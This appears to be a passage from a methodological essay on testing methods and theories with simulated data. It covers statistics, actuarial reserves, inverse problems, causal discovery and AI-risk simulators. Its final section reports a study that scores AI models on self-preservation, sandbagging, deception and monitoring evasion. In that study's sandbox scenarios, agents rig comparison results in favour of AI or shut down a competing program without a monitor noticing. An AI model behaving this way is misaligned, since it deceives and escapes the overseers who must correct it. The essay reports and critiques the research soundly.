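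A simulator is especially useful for testing a research method, because the people who built it know the true answer. Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, give an example from ecology. Ilkka Hanski had developed a common method for estimating how often a species dies out in some patches of habitat and colonises others. Atte Moilanen simulated species with different migration abilities and extinction risks, in landscapes with patches of different sizes and spacing, and then tried to recover these properties from the simulated records. Hanski's method gave less accurate estimates than a new method of Moilanen's, and its performance varied more between landscapes. Moilanen could establish this without observing a real species because the claim was about the estimation methods. Lehtinen and Raerinne note that whether it holds for real species depends on whether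 the simulated landscapes cover the relevant variety.

### Checking whether software recovers known answers

Statisticians routinely use simulation this way. In the basic procedure, called parameter recovery, they choose true values for a model's parameters, simulate data from the model, fit the model to the data and check whether the fit returns the values they chose. ArviZ's *Simulation-based calibration checking*, a guide for users of statistical software, recommends this for developing models and planning experiments.

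*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows that a single recovery can mislead, using an example adapted here. Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about an unknown quantity, and uses data to update it to a posterior distribution. In this example, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement equals the unknown quantity plus normal noise of variance 1. The true value is 0, but the simulated measurement happens to be 2.1. A correct program then returns a posterior with mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, whose central 80 percent interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. A faulty program that uses 10 for both variances returns the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. Its interval runs from −1.82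 to 3.92 and contains the true value, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one on this run.

Simulation-based calibration avoids the problem by repeating the exercise over the whole prior. Suppose the hospital team has written a program that estimates, from attack records, what share of attacks gets past the defences. The team would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a "true" share at random from the prior, say 12 percent.
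2. Simulate attack records for a hospital with that share.
3. Give the program the records but not the true share, and take nine random draws from the posterior that it computes.
4. Count how many of the nine draws lie below the true share. This rank is a whole number from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat the first four steps 1,000 times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the program is correct, the true share and the nine draws are ten random values from the same distribution, given the simulated records, so the true share is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Each rank should therefore come up about 100 times, although the count will usually vary by chance between about 76 and 124.

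The shape of the plot also gives clues about the fault. If the program is overconfident, its draws cluster too closely and the true share often lies outside the range of all nine, so ranks 0 and 9 are too common and the plot is U-shaped. If its posteriors are too wide, the plot has a hump in the middle. If its estimates are too low on average, high ranks are too common. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to use such checks to correct a program's intervals as well as to detect that they are wrong.

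The check itself has given wrong results. When Talts and colleagues applied a 2006 version to an ordinary linear regression, using software known to be very accurate, the plot indicated serious problems that did not exist. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the usual version could also miss a real error, by passing a program that ignores the data and returns the prior every time. The true share and the nine draws then all come from the prior, so the ranks are still even. Modrák and colleagues solve this by also ranking quantities that involve the data, such as the probability of the simulated records under each candidate share. A program that ignores the records will usually produce shares that fit them worse than the true one does, which makes the ranks uneven.

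Even the improved check compares only two implementations of one model, the code that simulates the data and the code that analyses them. Modrák and colleagues write that it cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind real data, and Talts and colleagues limit it to the computational side of an analysis. Suppose the team's model assumes that all hospitals have equally good defences. The program can pass perfectly, because the simulated hospitals fit that assumption, and still give badly misleading estimates for real hospitals whose defences differ widely. In the National Research Council's terms, the check is verification, although the paper by Talts and colleagues has "validating" in its title. A pass is good evidence that the program does the model's computations correctly, since a faulty program would often fail.

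### An insurance reserve that fails on its own terms

A verified program may still carry out a bad procedure, and a simulation can sometimes expose this even when all the procedure's assumptions hold. In insurance, for example, AIG had outside experts review its capital model before the financial crisis, then lost five times the amount that the model gave a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding. *Ersatz Model Tests* (Jarvis, Sharpe and Smith, 2016) cites this case in proposing that actuaries test their methods on artificial data as well as on historical records. An "ersatz" model is one estimated from past data and used in place of the unknown true model.

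Their first example is an insurer with ten years of losses: 26, 29, 40, 48, 59, 60, 69, 98, 278 and 293. The mean is 100. The insurer assumes that yearly losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common, large ones are rare and the mean determines everything else. The probability that a loss exceeds an amount *x* is e^(−*x*/*m*), where *m* is the mean. The insurer wants a reserve that next year's loss will exceed with a probability of only 0.5 percent, so it sets *m* to 100 and finds

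*x* = 100 × ln(200) = 529.83

Now suppose the insurer is right that losses are exponential, and only the true mean is unknown. A simulator draws ten losses, computes the reserve from their mean, draws an eleventh loss and records whether it exceeds the reserve. Over many repetitions, this happens in about 1.4 percent of cases, nearly three times the target. The insurer would run short about once in 70 years instead of once in 200.

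The result also follows from a short calculation. The reserve is 5.298 times the average of the ten losses, or 0.5298 times their sum *Y*. For a given sum, the probability that the next loss exceeds the reserve is e^(−0.5298*Y*/*m*). Averaging this over all the sums that ten exponential losses can produce gives

(1 + 0.5298)^(−10) = 0.0142

The true mean *m* drops out, so the method misses its target by the same amount whether losses average £100 or £100 million.

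This happens because ten losses give only a rough estimate of the mean, and underestimating the mean raises the probability of a loss above the reserve by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If the true mean is 100 but the ten years average 130, the reserve is 689 and the next loss exceeds it with a probability of 0.1 percent. If they average 70, the reserve is 371 and the probability is 2.5 percent. Errors of this size are ordinary with ten years of data, and the two probabilities average about 1.3 percent.

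This failure is informative because the test was as favourable to the method as possible. The simulator drew losses from an exponential distribution, as the insurer assumed, and the method still missed its target. A coding error cannot be to blame, since the calculation by hand gives the same figure. Historical records would have been a poor way to find the problem. Suppose fifty unrelated insurers set reserves this way, each from its own ten years of losses. If the true failure rate were 0.5 percent, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of them ran short in the following year. At 1.4 percent, the chance would still be 49 percent, so a year without failures would hardly distinguish the two rates.

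Jarvis and colleagues also test methods that allow for uncertainty about the mean. One Bayesian method raises the reserve to 698.65, and another, which uses only the largest past loss, raises it to 802.78. Both meet the target of 0.5 percent when losses are exponential. The researchers then make the methods' assumption false in two versions of the simulator, one where very large losses are more common than in an exponential distribution and one where bad years tend to follow each other. The table shows how often the next loss exceeds the reserve.

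| Simulated losses | Reserve from the mean | Bayesian reserve | Reserve from the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| More very large losses | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Correlated between years | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Jarvis and colleagues call the test with exponential losses a consistency test, because its data obey the method's assumptions. They call the other two robustness tests. The Bayesian method passes the consistency test exactly, but its failure rate in the robustness tests is two to three times the target. A report that included only the consistency test would not reveal this. The robustness tests are also limited, because someone must decide how extreme the artificial data should be. Jarvis and colleagues call this a social decision that mathematics cannot settle, and warn that a firm can hide weaknesses by testing too narrow a selection of data.

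No method passes every test. When losses are exponentially distributed with a true mean of 100, the Bayesian method forecasts an average loss of 111, so it would be a poor basis for setting premiums even though it gives the right reserve. Longer forecasts can be much worse. Jarvis and colleagues also fitted a standard inflation model to twenty years of data simulated by a model of the same type, then used it to forecast prices ten years ahead. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 1st percentile 9.5 percent of the time, instead of the expected 1 percent.

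### A simulated fleet of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee test their theory of AI agents and financial stability in a simulator built on the same structure as the theory. They describe their aim as "empirical falsification" and write that the simulation will either exhibit each claimed effect or refute it. How far the simulation could have refuted their claims depends on how they built it.

The simulator runs 500,000 episodes. Each episode is a customer session in which an agent takes up to 12 consequential actions. An attack or a similar event triggers harmful behaviour in 3 percent of episodes. In those episodes, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4 to 18 percent, the share of damage the firm can recover falls from 85 to 25 percent, and the reach of the damage is multiplied by 2.5.

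Nagaraj and Lee first report that risk factors get worse together. The average loss per episode is $1,775, but multiplying the factors' separate averages gives only $838. Episodes with a trigger, which worsens all the factors at once, make up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. Both results follow from the simulator's design. Because the trigger worsens every factor together, an estimate that treats them as independent has to be too low. Triggered episodes are also much more harmful than the rest and, at 3 percent of the total, there are enough of them to fill the worst 1 percent three times over.

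Nagaraj and Lee's main result concerns a "monoculture", a fleet of agents that all run on one model. A single agent needs $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99 percent level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, good luck for some offsets bad luck for others, and the amount falls to $153 per agent. If the 256 agents share a model, it falls only to $782. They present this result as a formal version of the warning that dependence on one model is dangerous.

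The source of the difference is a formula that banks use for loans that may default together. Each episode gets a score that combines a shared random factor *F* with a random factor ε of its own. The simulator triggers the episode if

√*r* · *F* + √(1 − *r*) · ε < Φ⁻¹(0.03) = −1.88

Both factors follow the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and *r* is the correlation between scores, which Nagaraj and Lee set to 0.55. If *r* is 0, the shared factor has no influence and agents succeed or fail independently. When *r* is close to 1, almost all agents succeed or fail together.

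In a very large fleet, individual luck averages out, so the share of triggered agents depends only on *F*. For a given value of *F*, the share is

Φ((−1.88 − √*r* · *F*) / √(1 − *r*))

Low values of *F* are bad for the fleet. The worst 1 percent of cases begins where *F* is −2.33, and putting this value into the formula gives the share of triggered agents that a fleet exceeds only 1 percent of the time:

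| Correlation *r* | Share of agents triggered, 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.55 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 67% |

The average share is 3 percent in every row. At a correlation of 0.55, the fleet must prepare for 41 percent of its agents failing together, compared with 3 percent at a correlation of 0. The gap between $782 and $153 therefore follows from the choice of 0.55. Any correlation above zero would have produced a gap, so the simulation could have contradicted the claim only if the code or the mathematics contained an error. The result has a fixed-outcome probability of practically 1 as evidence that real fleets of agents fail together.

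The calculation is still useful because it identifies what to measure. Shared models are a moderate danger if *r* is closer to 0.05 and an extreme one if it is closer to 0.55. Incident records could help settle which is right if they showed how often agents at different firms fail at the same time, both with and without a common model. Nagaraj and Lee have no such records. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur, but the case for doing so at high cost depends on a correlation that nobody has yet measured.

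### Why reversibility cannot replace prevention in the model

Nagaraj and Lee's other central finding is that the ability to undo harm cannot make up for a failure to prevent it. In their simulator, reviewers can block harmful actions before they take effect, and recovery measures can reduce the damage afterwards. They tried many combinations of the two and found a sharp boundary in the level of review, below which no amount of recovery kept the probability of an irreversible catastrophe within the limit of 1 in 1,000 episodes.

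This boundary also follows directly from the inputs. The catastrophes in the simulator are irreversible money transfers, and Nagaraj and Lee set the recoverable share of these losses to zero. The limit applies to the probability that such a transfer goes through. Review lowers that probability, but recovery is not part of the calculation, so a firm's spending on recovery doesn't change it. Nagaraj and Lee give the same explanation for the boundary.

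They then prove a stronger theorem about a simplified version of the model with a third safeguard, prevention, which makes some catastrophic actions impossible, for instance by denying the agent a permission. The theorem shows that without prevention, no combination of review and recovery can bring the financial risk within the firm's limit. One of its assumptions is that only prevention affects catastrophic losses. In the simulator, by contrast, reviewers block 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones.

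The conclusion depends on this difference. The theorem uses expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1 percent of episodes, which the firm limits to $2,500. Without prevention, catastrophes alone bring it to at least $147,979. If reviewers stopped each catastrophic action with probability *q*, whatever its size, this figure would fall in proportion to 1 − *q*. With *q* at 90 percent, it would be about $14,800, still far above the limit. At 98.3 percent it would reach the limit, and better review could then in principle replace prevention. The theorem cannot establish how often human reviewers catch such actions in real workplaces, because it assumes they never do.

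Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can stop some catastrophes, and call it a claim about how a system is built that its designers must defend case by case, "not a universal law". They describe the single shared factor as a strong structural assumption. They also call their parameters illustrative and calibration unsolved, and ask readers to take the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". Read this way, the simulations work well as possibility proofs and as checks on the mathematics.

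Some results were harder to foresee. In one test, Nagaraj and Lee changed only the measure of financial risk. When they measured risk by the loss that only 1 percent of episodes exceed, moderate levels of review and recovery kept the fleet within its $2,500 limit. When they used expected shortfall, no level of either was enough, because expected shortfall reflects how large the very worst losses are and the first measure does not. A firm using only the first measure would have approved a design that exceeds the limit under the second.

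In a stress test, Nagaraj and Lee fixed a set of safeguards that met all their limits for a single episode, then worsened the inputs one at a time. Increasing the chance of a harmful action at each step by half broke almost every limit. Doubling the trigger rate broke the limits on financial loss and on catastrophes. The most useful surprise was that raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of the limits, even though, by the formula above, it raises the share of a large fleet that must be expected to fail together from 41 to 67 percent.

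The combined score follows the same standard normal distribution at every value of *r*, so each episode taken alone still has a 3 percent chance of a trigger. The correlation affects only how often triggers coincide. Like the other results, this follows from the equations, but it does not depend on the illustrative numbers. In any model, a limit applied to one episode at a time cannot reveal a change that affects only how episodes fail together. A supervisor who approves agents one by one would therefore miss a growing dependence on a shared model, whatever the true correlation is.

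## Synthetic data that suits the method being tested

Nagaraj and Lee tested a theory in a simulator built from the theory's own equations. Researchers who invent data-analysis methods often do something similar when they generate artificial data and show that their method finds the right answer. Some of these methods have since been tried on data or in tests that their inventors did not choose, and comparing the results shows how much of the early success came from the choice of test.

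### The inverse crime

In an inverse problem, researchers work backwards from measurements to a hidden cause. In electrical impedance tomography, for example, a medical scanner passes weak currents through the body and measures voltages at electrodes on the skin. A program then estimates the electrical conductivity of the tissue inside. It uses a forward model, which predicts the voltages that a given pattern of conductivity would produce, and searches for the pattern whose predicted voltages fit the measured ones.

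Developers usually try such a program on simulated measurements first, and the most convenient source of these is the forward model already in the program. Using one model for both purposes is the inverse crime. For example, a simple ultrasound scanner finds the depth of a boundary inside the body from the time *t* that an echo takes to return. If sound travels at speed *v*, the depth is *vt*/2. The scanner's program uses a speed of 1,540 metres per second, a usual figure for soft tissue. In a simulation with the same speed, a boundary at 5 centimetres returns an echo after 64.9 microseconds, and the program recovers exactly 5 centimetres. In fat, where sound travels at about 1,450 metres per second, a real echo from the same depth takes 69.0 microseconds, and the program puts the boundary at 5.3 centimetres. The simulation cannot reveal this error, and the program would pass even if both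 used 3,000 metres per second, about twice the real speed.

The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in a textbook on the scattering of waves. They warned that the practice leads to "trivial inversion" and called for simulated data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one that inverts the data. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin concludes that researchers need not always avoid the practice and that its results are not always trivial.

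Wirgin's best example is a flat mirror whose distance a researcher infers from a reflected wave. The researcher can measure only the point in its cycle at which the wave returns, so mirrors half a wavelength apart produce identical data. If the mirror is 35 centimetres away and the wavelength is 20 centimetres, the program finds ten possible positions within a metre (5, 15, 25, 35 centimetres and so on), even with perfect data from its own model. The test has exposed a real ambiguity, and the researcher can use the same model to find a way to resolve it. A second wave with a wavelength of 14 centimetres gives possible positions 7 centimetres apart, and 35 centimetres is the only position within the metre that fits both waves.

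Wirgin's other argument is weaker. Suppose the simulator computes a measurement as *x* + 0.2*x*², while the program assumes that it is *x*. If the true value is 0.5, the measurement is 0.55, so the program's estimate is 10 percent too high. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should use the same model in both. But the process behind real measurements nearly always differs somewhat from the program's model. Developers need to know how much error this difference causes, and a test that uses the same model in both hides that error.

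The mirror example fits the rule that a failure in a synthetic test is stronger evidence than a pass. A program that cannot find a unique answer in data from its own model will not find one in messier data. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, Lionheart therefore treats the same-model test as a first diagnostic for the program, much like parameter recovery in statistics, and objects only when researchers present such results as evidence of how well the program works.

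### New solver, same physics

For later tests, Lionheart recommends an independent forward model. Forward models usually divide the body into a mesh of small cells, and Lionheart's minimum is to simulate the data on a much finer mesh that does not merely subdivide the program's own cells. Actual tests can be less strict. *Modified Tikhonov regularization for identifying several sources* (2020) generated data on a 64 × 64 mesh and inverted them on a 32 × 32 grid. This doubles the resolution, but only by splitting each large cell into four, and the equations stay the same.

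A recent test shows what such a change can establish. In *AdjointFlow*, Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct objects from the waves they scatter. They generated the training data with an eighth-order solver (higher-order solvers approximate the wave equation more closely on a given grid) and tested the network on measurements from less accurate solvers. The table gives the percentage error in the reconstructed images for three sets of artificial objects. Shepp–Logan is a standard artificial image of a head.

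| Objects | Eighth-order solver | Sixth-order solver | Fourth-order solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepp–Logan | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.726 |
| Triangles | 1.108 | 1.122 | 1.112 |
| Overlapping squares | 1.143 | 1.150 | 1.242 |

The measurements from the fourth-order and eighth-order solvers differed by up to 10 percent, but only the Shepp–Logan error changed much, and it remained below 1 percent. In a similar test on seismic imaging, the error was 9.7 percent with either of two solvers. These results are good evidence that the network has not merely learned the quirks of one numerical scheme. But all the solvers approximate the same wave equation, so the tests don't show that the network would be accurate if that equation misdescribed the physics. In the ultrasound example, a more precise clock in the simulator would not correct the speed of sound. Hanold and colleagues also added random noise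 to the measurements, which increased the error far more in some cases. With 10 percent noise, the error for brain scans rose from 3.4 to 21.6 percent.

Machine learning has made it harder to say when a test commits the inverse crime. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) uses one model to generate both its training examples and its test data. The paper says this is not an inverse crime, since the method learns only from the examples and never uses the model itself. It adds that in real applications one device might produce both sets of measurements. That defence works if the examples come from the device, but a method trained on a simulator's examples can learn the simulator's errors, and test data with the same errors will not reveal them.

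Even an archive of real measurements can hide shared assumptions. Seismic surveys and medical scans rarely come with a known true image, so developers often train new programs on images reconstructed by older ones. In *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026) prove that the new program inherits the old one's assumptions about any feature the measurements cannot detect. In the simplest case they analyse, if the old program's assumed spread for such a feature was half the true spread, the new program's 95 percent intervals contain the truth only 67 percent of the time. A handful of known true images can reveal this error, which simulation-based calibration cannot detect.

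### Variance that gave away the answer

Causal discovery programs try to infer from data which variables cause which. The true causes are rarely known for real data, so researchers test the programs on simulated data. They generate a random graph in which each arrow leads from a cause to its effect and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. They then compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own random noise. The program receives only the values and has to recover the arrows.

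Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, discovered that the data in common tests of this kind gave away much of the answer. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the type of graph just described.) Suppose A causes B, and B equals *w* times A plus independent noise. The variances then add up:

Var(B) = *w*² Var(A) + Var(noise)

B's variance is A's variance multiplied by *w*², plus the variance of B's own noise. Researchers commonly drew the weights at random from the ranges 0.5 to 2 and −2 to −0.5. Two-thirds of such weights are larger than 1 in size, which means B must vary more than A. The average value of *w*² is 1.75, so variance tends to grow quickly from cause to effect. In a chain of four variables with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25, 8.3 and 19.7. With weights of 0.5 they would still increase, but only from 1 to 1.33.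 A weak link reverses the order only if it removes more variance than the effect's own noise adds. If the last weight in the first chain were 0.5, the fourth variable would have a variance of 0.25 × 8.3 + 1 = 3.1, below the third variable's 8.3.

Reisach and colleagues' measure of this pattern, varsortability, is the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance puts every cause before its effects, and 0.5 means that variance gives no information about causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the simulated graphs.

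To find out how much this helped, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple program with two steps:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Predict each variable from all those before it, using a form of regression that drops weak links, and draw an arrow for each link that remains.

This program performed about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading programs that search for the best graph by continuous optimisation. The way NOTEARS and GOLEM score graphs makes it likely that they were sorting by variance too, although this program's success did not prove it. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. Suppose A has a variance of 1 and causes B with a weight of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1. The correct arrow leaves an error of 1 for A, which has no cause in the graph, and 1 for B, a total of 2. The reversed arrow leaves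 3.25 for B and 0.31 for A, a total of 3.56, so NOTEARS chooses the correct arrow. If someone records A in units ten times smaller, its variance rises to 100. The totals become 101 for the correct arrow and 34 for the reversed one, so NOTEARS gets the direction wrong although nothing about the causes has changed.

Reisach and colleagues then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM, which had been excellent on the raw data, became far worse. Another version of GOLEM improved but still failed to recover the true graph. The sorting program did no better than one that puts the variables in random order. Older programs that do not depend on the scale of the data had gained no advantage from it in the raw data. In a real data set on signals between proteins, varsortability was only 0.57, and the programs did not rank as they had in the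 simulations.

Standardising leaves some clues to causal direction. In the chain of four variables, the correlations between neighbours are 0.83, 0.94 and 0.97 in the direction of the arrows, because each variable inherits a larger share of its variance than the one before. Rescaling leaves correlations unchanged, so a program can still guess the direction of a chain better than chance by looking for rising correlations. The designer of a simulated test can remove known patterns, but a program may still exploit one that nobody has noticed. Reisach and colleagues therefore recommend reporting varsortability and including their sorting program in every benchmark, so that readers can see what a trivial method achieves on the same data.

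### Tests on synthetic data alone

Research on causal models relied heavily on synthetic data between 2014 and 2018. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed papers from five major computer science conferences and a series of workshops in that period. Of the 91 papers that evaluated a method, 74 (81 percent) used synthetic data, though the survey also gives the figure as 84 percent. Thirty of those 74 (41 percent) used only synthetic data. Only 6 of the 91 compared a method's predictions with the measured effects of real interventions, although most causal models are meant to predict such effects.

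Gentzel and colleagues point out that researchers tend to generate data that match their own assumptions. For instance, someone whose program outputs a directed graph will tend to generate the data from a directed graph. They also tested whether more realistic synthetic data would solve the problem. They ran experiments on three real software systems, including a Postgres database, where they could repeat the same query under different settings and measure each setting's true effect. They then fitted causal models to the results, generated synthetic data from these models and ranked three discovery programs on both the experimental and the synthetic data. For one system some of the rankings agreed, but for Postgres they differed considerably. The rankings also depended on which program had supplied the model used to generate the synthetic data. Gentzel and colleagues still consider synthetic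 data useful for finding out when a program fails, but only as a first step.

Some newer work on causal analysis also takes the second step. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents plan a study, write the code for it and generate synthetic data to check that code. Some of the data contain a known effect, and others deliberately violate an assumption to check that the code flags the violation. The agents revise the code for up to 12 rounds and then apply it to real data. Girshovitz and colleagues compared the results with those of a script that an AI model wrote in one attempt, using 33 cases from a benchmark of observational studies.

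The checked code had an average relative error of 30 percent when the question was precise, against 39 percent for the single script, but the single script was more accurate when the question was vague. The checks also led the system to withhold some estimates because the data could not support a causal claim, a benefit that accuracy scores do not capture. Since some of the final code never passed the synthetic checks, the comparison does not show how much passing them improves accuracy. It also covers only estimates of effect size, not the discovery of a whole causal graph. Still, checking code against synthetic data, even with planted failures, did not reliably bring the answers closer to the benchmark.

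### Making a useless method look good

Researchers may deliberately choose data that suits their method. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a sensible-sounding statistical method that they had no reason to expect would predict better, and set out to make it look like an improvement. Their method, AINET, predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient has a disease. It modifies the elastic net, an established kind of regression that shrinks the influence of each variable to avoid overfitting. AINET shrinks the influence of some variables more than others, based on importance ratings from a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

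They first published a plan and ran an honest comparison. The plan covered 128 scenarios, with between 100 and 5,000 patients and a disease that affected 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. For each scenario they planned 2,000 simulated data sets and tested the predictions on 10,000 new patients each time. They scored each method by the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes. AINET scored almost the same as the elastic net and did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

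Pawel and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They altered the generator so that only a few variables affected the outcome and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few cases of disease for each variable.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET was still hardly better than the method it was based on.
3. They reported only the scenarios with few cases per variable, where AINET looked best.

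Each change has a plausible justification. Real diseases can involve non-linear effects, the remaining competitors still cover a range of simple and flexible methods, and journals want concise results. No figure in the final comparison is false. The 2,000 repetitions make each score precise, but the reader still sees only the favourable scenarios. A reviewer might ask why the elastic net is missing, but could not tell that the generator had changed unless the original plan was public.

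Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do this with intent to deceive. Simulations are easy to repeat, and people who expect a method to work easily find reasons to prefer the settings in which it does. Lionheart describes a similar habit in medical imaging, which he calls tweaking. Developers who already know what a picture should show adjust a program's settings until the picture looks right. He admits that his own work contains some of the pitfalls he describes, and recommends blind trials. AI risk modelers have the same freedom whenever they can change a scenario and run their simulator again.

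### When other people run the test

Researchers can estimate the size of the bias using comparisons by people with no stake in the outcome. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined papers on classification methods, which sort cases into categories. None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method and compared it with others on real data concluded that the new method was worse overall. Roughly a third claimed it was better in general, and the rest described it as at least competitive. Of 12 papers that only compared existing methods, 5 named no clear winner.

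These figures might simply mean that new methods are better. To separate progress from bias, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, followed pairs of methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7 percent). When researchers who had invented neither method compared the same pairs in later studies, the newer one won 64.3 percent of 77 comparisons. So the newer methods were better on average, but they won much less often than their inventors' papers suggested.

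In a second analysis, which counted each part of a paper separately, the newer methods won 83.2 percent of comparisons in the papers that introduced them and 61.2 percent in neutral papers. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that the person who extracted the results knew which studies were neutral and expected to find a bias, that many comparisons came from the same papers, and that the count doesn't reflect how large each win was.

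The figures allow a rough estimate of the fixed-outcome probability *s*. Suppose new methods win every fixed comparison, and win open ones as often as they do in neutral studies. To reach the inventors' rate of 94.7 percent, *s* must satisfy

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.643 = 0.947

which gives *s* = 0.85. The second analysis gives 0.57. A win reported by the inventors could then multiply the odds that their method is better by at most 1.2 or 1.8. The higher estimate of *s* is fragile, because it depends on a single defeat in 19 comparisons, and a second defeat would have reduced it to 0.71. Both estimates also include everything that keeps defeats out of print, such as favourable data, extra effort spent on the new method and failures that nobody published.

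*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes an experiment to find out how such gaps arise. The researchers took two methods, reproduced the test from the paper that introduced each one, and then ran each method through the other's test. Because they didn't choose either test themselves, they had less room to favour one method. Two teams with rival theories of AI accidents could swap simulators in the same way. This would show how far each theory's success depends on its own team's simulator, but not which simulator is closer to real accidents.

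## A loss-of-control score tested on scenarios built from the same factors

Nagaraj and Lee wrote the rules that every agent in their simulator followed, but in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Yao Huang, Yichi Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a theory on real AI models, whose behaviour they did not write. The theory is about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside effective human control and regaining that control is very difficult or impossible. Because it would be unsafe to wait for such an event, Huang and colleagues built a score from many short tests and compared it with how often the same models misbehaved in longer sandbox scenarios. Across 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

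### How the score works

The theory comes partly from criminology. According to some accounts in that field, harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. Huang and colleagues turn these conditions into three factors, divide the factors into 13 aspects and measure the aspects with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | 10 |
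| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Autonomy, cyber capability, chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth or safety. Situational awareness means a model recognising the setting it is running in, and sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test. To measure sycophancy, the researchers dispute a model's correct answers with increasingly strong rebuttals and record how soon it abandons its answer. To measure self-preservation, they find dilemmas on which a model always chooses the same option, change that option so that it threatens the model's survival, and count how often the model's choice changes.

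Each task produces a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for riskier behaviour. Huang and colleagues average the tasks for each aspect and the aspects for each factor, and then multiply the factors:

Loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all three conditions at once. In their view, a capable model with a bad motive is still controllable if it cannot evade monitoring. A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12, and the models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The formula has no weights tuned to the failure rates, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the high correlation.

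### Four hundred sandbox cases

The failure rates come from 20 scenarios, each combining one aspect from each factor. One combines pro-AI bias, autonomy and deception. An agent has to compare a conventional program with an AI system. The conventional program does better, and the risky act is to change the results in the AI system's favour. Another scenario combines self-preservation, cyber capability and deception. The agent is running out of memory on a shared computer, and the risky act is to shut down a competing program.

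Huang and colleagues wrote 20 cases for each of 20 scenarios. The cases within a scenario differ only in surface details, so the 400 cases cover only 20 distinct situations. A case counts as a failure only if the agent commits the risky act and a monitor, the AI model GPT-4.1, does not detect it.

The main result uses one overall score and one average failure rate for each model. Huang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each model in each scenario by multiplying only the three aspects that the scenario combines. Across these 260 pairs of scores and failure rates, the correlation was 0.57. Within their four groups of scenarios, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

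Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 71 percent for the differences between models and 32 percent for the pairs. Some of the remaining variation in the pairs is chance, because each failure rate comes from only 20 cases. If a model's true failure rate in a scenario were 30 percent, the observed rate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

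Thirteen models are also a small sample. The usual way to find a 95 percent interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

For *r* = 0.84, *z* is 1.22. With 13 models, its standard error is 1/√(13 − 3) = 0.316, so the interval runs from 0.60 to 1.84. Converting these limits back gives a correlation between 0.54 and 0.95. The score would account for 29 percent of the differences between models at the lower end and 90 percent at the upper end.

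This calculation assumes that the 13 models are independent. Five are Qwen models from Alibaba and two are DeepSeek models, and models from one developer tend to share training data and methods. If the 13 models provided only as much information as eight independent models, one per developer, the interval would widen to between 0.33 and 0.97. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allow for such relationships in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by resampling whole model families when they calculate intervals.

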